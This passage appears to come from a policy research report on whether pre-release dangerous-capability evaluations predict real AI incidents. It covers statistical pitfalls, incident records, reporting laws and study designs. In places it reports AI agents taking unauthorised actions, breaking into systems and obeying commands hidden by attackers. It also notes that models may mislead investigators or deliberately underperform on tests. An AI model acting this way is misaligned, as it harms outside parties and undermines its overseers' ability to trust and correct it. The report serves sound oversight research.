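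The cancellation doesn't show that the tests were right. GPT-6.1 Astra might have caused serious incidents, or it might have caused no more trouble than the model before it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That version's public record won't be evidence of how GPT-6.1 Astra would have performed.

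Restricted models produce some data, but from unusual users. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release because of its hacking skills, went to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview states that these organisations maintain important software and may use the model only for cybersecurity. A year without misuse by them would be weak evidence of what criminals would do with it.

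Low exposure can also hide a high harm rate. Suppose a restricted model causes 20 harms per million uses, ten times the rate of model A in the first illustration, but people use it only a million times. If each harm has a 5% chance of being reported, the records would contain about one incident for the restricted model and ten for model A, even though the restricted model is more dangerous per use.

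Removing the highest-scoring models weakens the correlation among those that remain. Driving tests have the same difficulty, because the learners who fail don't get licences and nobody finds out how often they would have crashed. If the relation between score and harm is linear with an even scatter, the correlation among released models is

$$r_{\text{released}} = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}},$$

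where $r$ is the correlation that all models would show if developers released every one. The term $u$ is the spread of scores among released models divided by the spread among all of them. As an illustration, with $r = 0.6$ and $u = 0.5$, the correlation drops to 0.35.

Statisticians can sometimes correct for this selection if they know the rule that determined which cases were selected. AI companies' release decisions don't follow a clear rule. Anthropic notes that its safety policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's head of safety systems described safety decisions as involving trade-offs. A correction would therefore have to rely on guesses about what each company would have done if a model had scored slightly differently.

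### Few models, closely related

The usual test for a correlation asks how often one at least this far from zero would occur by chance if there were no relationship. For that to happen less than 5% of the time with $n$ models, the correlation has to exceed

$$r_{\min} = \frac{t}{\sqrt{n-2+t^2}},$$

where $t$ comes from a standard table and is 2.447 for 8 models and 2.101 for 20. The minimum is about 0.71 with 8 models and 0.44 with 20. The correlation of 0.35 from the previous illustration would need about 32 models.

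A small study is likely to miss a real relationship. If the true correlation is 0.5, a study of 8 models has about a 25% chance of finding a significant result, and a study of 20 has a little over 60%. With 8 models, a positive correlation is significant only if it is above 0.71, so any significant positive result would overstate the true correlation of 0.5. An observed correlation of 0.71 in a study that size is consistent with a true value from about 0.01 to 0.94.

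Small incident counts add more noise. Suppose we expect one incident from one model and two from another. The second is twice as dangerous, but the first will have at least as many incidents about 39% of the time.

These calculations also assume that the models are independent, which versions of the same model are not. They share training data, methods, safeguards and often customers. If $n$ models come in families of $m$, a rough estimate of how many independent models they are worth is

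$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho_S\,\rho_R},$$

where $\rho_S$ and $\rho_R$ measure how similar the scores and the incident rates are within a family, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Take an invented set of 20 models in five families of four, with both similarities at 0.8. They are worth about 7 independent models, and the minimum correlation rises from 0.44 to about 0.75.

Even large datasets can contain very few models. The 60 pairs of rates that Williams and colleagues compared came from only three releases in one series. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two products with separate users and incident records, but a study of training compute would have to treat them as one model.

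### Compute, date, users and press

Newer models tend to use more compute, score higher, have more users and attract more press coverage. These will all correlate with each other and with the number of incidents.

Suppose, to illustrate, that release date has a correlation of 0.9 with evaluation scores and 0.8 with recorded incidents. Even if scores and incidents have no other connection, the correlation between them will be

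$$0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72,$$

just enough to be statistically significant with 8 models. The researcher could replace the scores with the length of each model's name, and if names had grown steadily longer over the years, she might get a similar result.

She can try to remove the effect of date by calculating a partial correlation:

$$r_{SR\cdot T} = \frac{r_{SR}-r_{ST}\,r_{RT}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ST}^2)(1-r_{RT}^2)}},$$

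where $T$ is the release date. With the same invented figures, an observed correlation of 0.75 between scores and incidents leaves a partial correlation of 0.11. An observed correlation of 0.80 leaves 0.31. A difference of 0.05 is well within the margin of error for 20 models, but it nearly triples the answer. Compute, users and press coverage would need adjusting for too, and 20 models can't support all those adjustments.

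GPT-5 came out after GPT-4.5 but probably used less compute. A dataset with many such pairs could begin to distinguish the effect of compute from the effect of release date, but a single pair helps only a little.

### The missing comparison group

Laws and company policies direct testing towards large models, so small ones are seldom tested for dangerous capabilities. Researchers need those missing results to compare small models with large ones and judge whether compute is a good way to choose which models to test.

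In a hypothetical group of 100 models, the 10 large ones have evaluations and the 90 small ones don't. Six of the large models, or 60%, have a recorded harm. If 54 of the small models do too, their rate is also 60%, and size doesn't predict harm. If only 9 do, their rate is 10%, and large models are six times as likely to have a recorded harm. The large models' evaluations are identical in both cases, so they don't help distinguish one case from the other.

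Counting incidents involving small models would settle that question, at least if the records named the models. It wouldn't show whether an evaluation would have identified the harmful ones. To find that out, someone would have to test a sample of small models, including ones nobody suspects of causing harm. If only large models are evaluated, the results might show which of them are likely to cause incidents, but not whether it was sensible to exempt the smaller ones.

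If every tested model is near the frontier, their scores and compute lie in a narrow range, which weakens a correlation just as withholding the highest scorers does. A weak correlation among ten frontier models is therefore compatible with a strong one across all models.

### Failures too rare to see

If a failure occurs with probability $p$ in each conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ conversations is

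$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

Williams and colleagues describe a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. In a test with 1 million conversations, $np$ is 0.1, so the chance of missing the failure is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%. If the product then handled a billion conversations, the expected number of failures would be 100.

The same formula gives the most that a clean test can rule out. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

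$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

One million conversations without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 per million, or 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. The developer would need 30 million conversations without a failure to lower the bound to one in 10 million. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a commentary on early medical trials, recommends choosing the confidence level to suit the purpose. At 99% confidence, the bound is about $4.6/n$, where $n$ is the number of conversations.

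Medical researchers have long used the $3/n$ rule for side effects that don't appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such a trial to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients took part and for how long. The rule assumes that every failure gets noticed. If a grader misses half of all dangerous answers, the upper bound on their true rate doubles.

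After release, the problem is much worse because most harms may go unrecorded. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of people say they have not had a burglary with one where only 10% have answered. No burglaries reported means far more in the first city. For AI incidents, the chance that one use leads to a recorded harm is $hq$, so zero records in $N$ uses gives an upper bound of

$$h \lesssim \frac{3}{Nq}.$$

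Suppose a billion uses produce no recorded incidents. If every harm is recorded, the expected number of harms is probably no more than about 3. If only 1% are recorded, it could be as high as 300. Researchers who don't know $q$, the share of harms that are recorded, can't calculate this bound.

Drug regulators try to avoid this difficulty. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that when a side effect appears only after a drug goes on sale, regulatory guidance advises companies to estimate how common it is by applying the $3/n$ rule to the patients they studied, rather than by using voluntary reports. This can make the side effect look more common than it is, but regulators evidently prefer that to a number based on an unknown share of cases.

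Williams and colleagues suggest measuring rare failures by sampling more heavily from conversations where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for the extra weight. Suppose all failures occur in one type of conversation, which makes up 1% of the total, and one in 100,000 conversations of that type fails. The overall rate is then one in 10 million. A sample of a million conversations of that type would contain about 10 failures, and multiplying the observed rate by 0.01 would give an estimate of the overall rate. But the developer has to know where failures are likely. Williams and colleagues also warn that a new tool or ability may cause failures in situations that old conversations don't contain.

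*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses another method, extrapolation. It estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad response, and tracks how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a bad response, the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If that pattern continues, the riskiest of 10 million queries would have a 1 in 10 chance.

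Jones and colleagues report successful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested, including for queries seeking help with dangerous chemical synthesis. Their method improves on the $3/n$ rule, which gives only an upper bound on the failure rate, but it still depends on the observed pattern continuing and on future queries resembling the tested ones. It also forecasts only what a model will write, not whether anyone will use the answer to hurt people.

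### Whether validation is possible at all

For common harms such as fraud or deleted files, it could become possible to check evaluations against real harm despite these obstacles. AI companies could share records of how much people use each model and which safeguards were active. Compulsory reporting would raise the share of harms that are recorded and make that share easier to estimate. Testing some small models would provide the missing comparison group. The number of models also grows every year, although related versions will always add less evidence than unrelated models would.

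Selection bias is harder to overcome. Companies can release a worrying model in stages and watch what happens, but the models that look most dangerous will always have the least outcome data, which is as it should be.

For catastrophic harms, the sceptic is mostly right. Suppose models that an evaluation flags are in truth twice as likely as others to be involved in a catastrophe. A study with equal exposure in both groups, an 80% chance of detecting the difference and the usual 5% significance level would need about

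$$(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{2+1}{2-1}\right)^2 \approx 71$$

catastrophes. The two decimals are the standard values for that significance level and that chance of detection. The required number hardly depends on how rare catastrophes are, because making them rarer only makes the study longer. Better reporting can't solve this, since the obstacle is that there are (fortunately) too few events.

Researchers could check an evaluation against lesser harms, but applying the result to catastrophes would require a large assumption. A test that predicts which models help people write scam emails may not predict which would help build a biological weapon, because the people, skills and obstacles are different. Researchers can measure some of the steps a catastrophe would require, as in the laboratory trial with novices, but combining those measurements into a probability also requires assumptions that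 no incident data can confirm.

Barnett and Thiergart think the prospects for evaluations differ by type of catastrophe. For misuse, evaluators only have to be better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, because attackers can't use an ability that no human can draw out. They consider this possible in principle but think current evaluations don't achieve it. A misaligned system acting on its own might use abilities that its testers never found, and it might deliberately do badly on the test. More data on ordinary incidents would not remove either difficulty.

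## Data and study designs that could test the link

To check evaluations against common harms, researchers would need companies to keep linked records of each model version and each incident. Much of the information already exists in safety documents, usage logs and customer complaints, but nobody outside the companies can link it.

### A minimum record

Take an invented coding agent, Heron 3.2, and one kind of harm, the permanent loss of a user's data. The model's record might look like this:

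| Model record | Heron 3.2 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Exact version | Heron 3.2, build of 1 March |
| Training compute | About $10^{26}$ FLOP |
| Evaluation | 2,000 simulated coding tasks that tempt the agent to delete data; permanent loss in 6 |
| Elicitation and inference budget | Tuned prompts and standard tools; one attempt per task, up to 10 million tokens |
| Forecast, registered 4 March | 20 losses per million runs in the coding app over the first 90 days (80% interval: 8 to 50) |
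| Safeguards and their dates | User must confirm deletions, from release on 10 March; automatic backups, from 24 April |
| Exposure in the first 90 days | Coding app: 12 million runs; programmers' direct access: 30 million |

One of the incidents might then have this record:

| Incident record | Case 17 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Version and product | Heron 3.2, coding app |
| Access | Could change the live database |
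| Dates | Happened 2 April, discovered 5 April, reported 9 April |
| Severity | A small firm lost three days of orders, worth about $40,000 |
| Causal role | The agent ran the deletion command; the user had confirmed a vaguely worded request |
| How it was found | Customer complaint, checked against the firm's own server logs |

Knowing when safeguards were introduced can change how accurate a forecast appears. Suppose that, during the 90 days, users of the coding app lose data 360 times in the 6 million runs before the backups start and 120 times in the 6 million runs afterwards. Those are rates of 60 and 20 losses per million runs. The developer's forecast did not account for the backups, so it should be compared with the rate of 60, which is outside the forecast interval. The rate for the whole period is 40, well inside the interval, so without the start date the forecast would wrongly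 appear accurate.

Training compute reported to the nearest order of magnitude is precise enough to compare small models with large ones, and a company reveals little by publishing it. It is too coarse to judge a particular threshold, since everything from $3.2 \times 10^{24}$ to $3.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP rounds to the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$. On Epoch's estimates, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 would both round to $10^{26}$, although Opus 4 took about four times as much compute.

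The incident record has three dates because companies can be slow both to notice an incident and to report it. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Anthropic took 72 days to detect the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and OpenAI told Australia about a breach of its Medicare statistics portal 84 days after it happened. Fischer and Presta (2026) say in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI discovered the breach a month before reporting it. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened only that month.

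Investigators can't establish the causal role just by asking the agent. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, warn that models trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) have an incentive to mislead investigators. Rerunning the incident may not work either, because an AI system can respond differently under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes this problem in its account of a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency. Workshop participants also asked for common formats for incident records. The TechRadar article, by an executive at a security company, recommends using logs from the system the agent acted on, because the agent can't edit those logs if the system denies it access to them.

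### What the reporting laws would supply

Several laws already oblige developers to report incidents to a government:

| Duty | Who reports | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above $10^{26}$ FLOP | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services |
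| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | A new state office, DIGIT |
| US federal process (from October 2026) | AI developers | "Immediately", with no detailed procedure yet | White House task force |

The EU would collect the most useful details. Companies that sign its voluntary code of practice have 2 to 15 days to report an incident, depending on the harm. Their reports should cover the model involved, the harm, the chain of events and a root cause analysis, including any safeguards that failed. California's statute requires much less about each incident: the date, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it arose from the company's internal use of a model. It doesn't specifically require the model's version.

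Existing disclosure rules would supply other parts of the record. The EU already receives training compute figures. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their safety assessments before releasing a new frontier model. But none of these rules seems to require developers to forecast incidents or report the number of runs for each product, so a researcher with every report still couldn't calculate an incident rate.

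A researcher would also have very few reports to study. A reportable incident in California generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after* (2026) describes a catastrophe as an event that involves chemical or biological weapons, kills at least 50 people, or costs more than $1 billion through theft or damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls can also count. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that state officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the standard, and that New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition.

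The EU's definition may be too narrow as well. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Yet Fischer and Presta think it's unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident, because nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

GovAI would widen the reporting duties to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. California may do something similar. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice on adding loss-of-control incidents, and the recommendations he released on 18 November would expand incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These changes would help researchers because a study of predictive validity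 needs dozens of cases, and there will hopefully never be that many incidents that cause deaths or billion-dollar losses.

The federal process is less clear. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that on 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, said that disclosing and remedying incidents was mandatory but specified no penalties. *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (MeriTalk, 2026) suggests that about a week later the task force was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory. Its recommendations are due on 1 February 2027, 120 days after its creation on 4 October.

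NIST and two security agencies have published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them. The agencies recommend that companies keep the model's weights, the test environment, logs, and the actions that controls blocked, as far as an investigation needs them, and share incidents and near misses with two federal centres. Companies that did this would supply much of the incident record, including which safeguards were active.

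But the practices concern actions that nobody instructed, so the agencies don't count it as a control incident when an agent obeys commands that an attacker hid in an email. The espionage and ransomware campaigns that used Claude would presumably fall outside the definition too, although they are among the closest matches to developers' cyber warnings. A researcher therefore couldn't test forecasts of misuse using control incidents alone. Hoefer notes that the task force is taking a broader view that includes hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

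By December 2026, little of this had reached the public. A brief news search found no incident reports published by California. The state's law keeps individual reports confidential and provides for anonymised yearly totals from 2027. New York's law had not yet taken effect. It is unclear whether the EU had published any reports.

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from voluntary disclosures. TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by AI agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. In about half of them, the actions reached an outside party. The TechRadar writer's own tally is over 80. OpenAI published six reports in September and warned that they describe individual cases and aren't evidence of how often such cases occur, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety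 challenges remain* (2026).

### Using victims' reports to estimate what is missing

A separate US rule could provide a check on developers' reports by requiring most larger companies in 16 sectors, from energy to finance, to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. These reports would come from the victims, whose reasons for disclosing or withholding incidents differ from developers' reasons. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

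Two independent lists allow an estimate of the incidents that neither contains. Ecologists do this with fish, by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If developers report $n_1$ intrusions by AI agents, victims report $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\hat{T} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If developers report 40 intrusions, victims report 30, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 100. The lists together contain 58, so about 42 are missing. The estimate will be too low if conspicuous intrusions tend to appear on both lists. Victims may also fail to notice an intrusion, as happened to two of the organisations that Claude models broke into, or not know that an AI agent was responsible.

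### Forecasts registered before release

The most direct study would publish forecasts before a model's release and score them afterwards, as Williams and colleagues did for misbehaviour in ChatGPT. Here the forecasts would be about harm, such as the probability that a model will be involved in a serious fraud case within six months. One common measure of accuracy is the Brier score,

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-o_i)^2,$$

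where $f_i$ is a forecast probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the incident happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Twenty forecasts are too few to show whether evaluations help predict incidents, because a single incident can reverse the result. Suppose incidents follow in five of 20 cases. A forecaster who knows only the usual rate and says 25% every time gets a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. An evaluator says 60% for five cases, three of which have incidents, and 10% for the other fifteen, two of which do. Her score is 0.1475, about a fifth better. If one of the incidents had happened in a 10% case instead of a 60% case, her score would have been 0.1975, worse than that of the forecaster with no test results.

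An evaluator could score well by relying on the model's popularity instead of the test results. To measure what the evaluation adds, the organisers could give one team the test results and another only basic facts such as training compute, release date and expected use, then compare their scores. Forecasters would also have to state which safeguards they assume, since a filter added later could make a sound forecast look wrong.

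### Comparing incidents with uses that went well

Researchers could study AI incidents the way epidemiologists often study rare diseases, by starting with runs that led to an incident and comparing them with similar runs that didn't. This way, they wouldn't have to examine millions of uneventful runs.

She might take 100 runs in which a coding agent destroyed data and 400 in which it didn't, from the same weeks, on similar tasks and with similar access. She then checks how many used a model that had done badly on a pre-release test of destructive behaviour. Suppose 60 of the 100 harmful runs did, and 120 of the 400 harmless ones. The odds ratio is

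$$\frac{60/40}{120/280} = 3.5.$$

Because such losses are rare, this means the models with bad results destroyed data about 3.5 times as often per run. The 95% interval is roughly 2.2 to 5.5 if every run is treated as independent. If all 500 runs came from four models, that interval would be far too narrow, because the comparison is between models.

The design can show how much more often data loss happens with some models than with others, but not how often it happens overall. Uneven reporting could bias this ratio. If losses involving the models with bad results were twice as likely to be reported, the true ratio would be 1.75. Users may also give their riskiest jobs to particular models for reasons that matching on task type doesn't capture.

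### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can offer a new model to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and measure the harm at each stage. If it picks the users at random and leaves the rest on the old model, a difference in harm between the two groups must come from the change of model or from chance. This design separates the effect of the model from the effect of who uses it more cleanly than the other designs do.

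The first stage has to be large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose the old model destroys data 20 times per million runs and the new one 40 times. With a million runs each, the developer would expect 20 and 40 cases, a gap unlikely to arise by chance. With 100,000 runs each, it would expect 2 and 4, and could easily see more cases from the old model than the new one. Stages that last only a few weeks will miss harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

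The comparison requires random selection, so a release to hand-picked organisations, like that of Mythos Preview, would not work. Even with random selection, fraudsters can open many accounts until one gets the new model.

A single staged release compares only two models. To test whether evaluations predict harm, researchers would have to collect many such comparisons and see whether a worse test result usually goes with a rise in the harm rate. Even a dozen releases would be a small sample, and it would probably lack the models with the most alarming results because the developer would have cancelled their release.

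### Back-tests on open-weight models

Outsiders can often calculate the training compute of open-weight models, which they cannot do for the leading commercial models. The usual formula is six operations per parameter per token, so a family of models with 8, 70 and 400 billion parameters, each trained on 15 trillion tokens, would have taken about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$, $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ and $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Only the largest crosses the EU threshold. Researchers could run today's dangerous-capability tests on all three, including the smaller ones that nobody was required to test, and compare the results with past incidents.

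The weak point is measuring exposure, meaning how much a model is used. Anyone can run a downloaded model privately, and Matias and Zhang point out that open weights make it hard for the original developer to observe incidents. Download counts are a poor measure of use, since one person may use a single download every day for a year while an automated system may download the same file a thousand times without running it.

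A researcher who can only estimate exposure can still calculate how large an error would change her conclusion. If the large model has 30 recorded incidents and the small one 10, and reporting is equally good for both, the large model has the higher incident rate unless people use it at least three times as much. If every available indicator puts the ratio of use below two, that conclusion is fairly safe. If the indicators range from one to ten, she can't tell which model has the higher rate.

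People also modify open models, for example by training away their refusals, so an incident may involve a version that the researcher never tested. Because researchers already know which models have caused trouble, they should choose their tests and cut-offs before looking at the incident data. Even then, the study would cover only open models, and a test that predicts their incidents might not predict those of a commercial model with monitoring and filters.

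Matias and Zhang mention a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. This is good evidence of what such models can do and a reason to include them in studies, but a demonstration wouldn't count as an incident.

### Prediction evaluations

In 2024, Chan proposed prediction evaluations for GovAI, an exercise that needs fewer resources. They test whether people can use a model's results on one set of tests to predict its results on another set they haven't run.

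In Chan's main example, a company asks a regulator for permission to release a model and submits its test results. The regulator writes new tests of the same general type, with more varied inputs, and describes them to the company's staff. The staff, who are supervised and can't run the tests on the model, predict whether it will succeed at each task. The regulator then compares their predictions with the actual results. If the staff do little better than guessing, the regulator could demand more testing or closer monitoring, or block the release for now.

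If the model succeeds at 80 of 100 tasks, someone who always answers "yes" will be right 80% of the time, which is higher than the roughly 50% Chan expects from guessing on yes-or-no questions. He suggests a control group with only basic information about the model, which would account for this because its members could also answer "yes" every time.

Underestimating a dangerous ability is usually worse than overestimating it, so a regulator scoring companies' predictions might penalise underestimates more heavily. Companies would then learn to overestimate everything. Chan suggests grading the reasoning behind the predictions as well, or penalising companies that overestimate consistently across many exercises.

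Chan isn't certain that the exercise would be worthwhile. A developer who doubts its results could simply run more tests. And if nobody can predict test results well, learning that once would be useful, but repeating the exercise for each company would add little.

Even excellent predictions of test results would be indirect evidence about incidents. Forecasting a model's effect on the world requires knowing what situations it will meet and how it will behave in them, and Chan's proposal concentrates on behaviour. Suppose staff correctly predict that a model will succeed at 40% of unseen hacking tasks, and real targets are as difficult as the test ones. If 100 attempts get past the safeguards, about 40 will succeed, and if 10,000 do, about 4,000 will. The staff would get the same score on the prediction evaluation in both cases. Failing the evaluation is more informative, because people who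 can't predict the results of another test are unlikely to do better with the real world.

### Objections to sharing the data

Privacy is a serious concern, especially for studies that need records of harmless use, because the people in those records did nothing wrong and their conversations may include medical or business secrets. National Law Review's article on the federal practices advises companies to work out, before an incident happens, how to preserve logs while meeting their privacy obligations.

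Restricted access would address much of this concern. An outside researcher could send the company her analysis to run, or work in a secure room, and take away only totals. For Heron 3.2, weekly counts of runs and losses would be enough to calculate incident rates without anyone having to read a conversation. Slides from a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish formal reports to a government from the continuing exchange of safety information among companies, researchers and others. Researcher access would fit the second category and would not depend on governments releasing confidential reports.

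Companies also regard usage and training compute as trade secrets, but they could publish rounded figures. Rounding the number of runs to one significant figure would hide most of what a competitor would want to know, and it could inflate the calculated incident rate by at most 50%, usually by much less. An error of that size matters little when the harm rates of two models differ by a factor of five. Delaying publication by six months would make the figures even less valuable to competitors and hardly less valuable to researchers.

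Security is a better reason for secrecy, because a full account of how an agent broke into a system could help the next attacker, at least until someone repairs the flaw. Under the federal practices, companies would share timelines and transcripts with the affected organisations. GovAI wants independent investigators to examine serious incidents and share the lessons with the whole industry. An investigator could read everything and publish only the fields in the minimum record, which don't include the method of attack.

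That requires investigators whom both sides trust. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), under the White House accord of September 2026 companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and an independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027. Auditors paid by the companies may be reluctant to embarrass them. Matias and Zhang call for strong conflict-of-interest standards, and California's November recommendations would make independent testing compulsory. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) favours letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI, so the supply of independent experts may be small.

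The most serious objection to the data is that companies will report less if reports get them into trouble. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed, and when the engineers knew, would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. National Law Review advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, which can keep the findings confidential. Penalties for not reporting may not be enough to change companies' behavior. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report. If the company thinks it has a 20% chance of getting caught, the expected fine is at most $200,000, probably much less than the cost of a major lawsuit.

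GovAI therefore recommends trying safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. Matias and Zhang suggest making reports easier to file. In November the White House task force urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report. A limit that broad could also weaken the incentive to prevent incidents. A narrower rule could bar the use of a report in court but leave the company liable for the harm. Employees need protection too, and SB 53 prohibits retaliation against staff who disclose catastrophic risks.

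A safe harbour for developers that report incidents will change the incident counts. Developers' reports could double in the year after it begins even if their models are no more harmful than before. Researchers would need to record the date it began, as they do for safeguards, and compare developers' reports with victims' reports from the same months.
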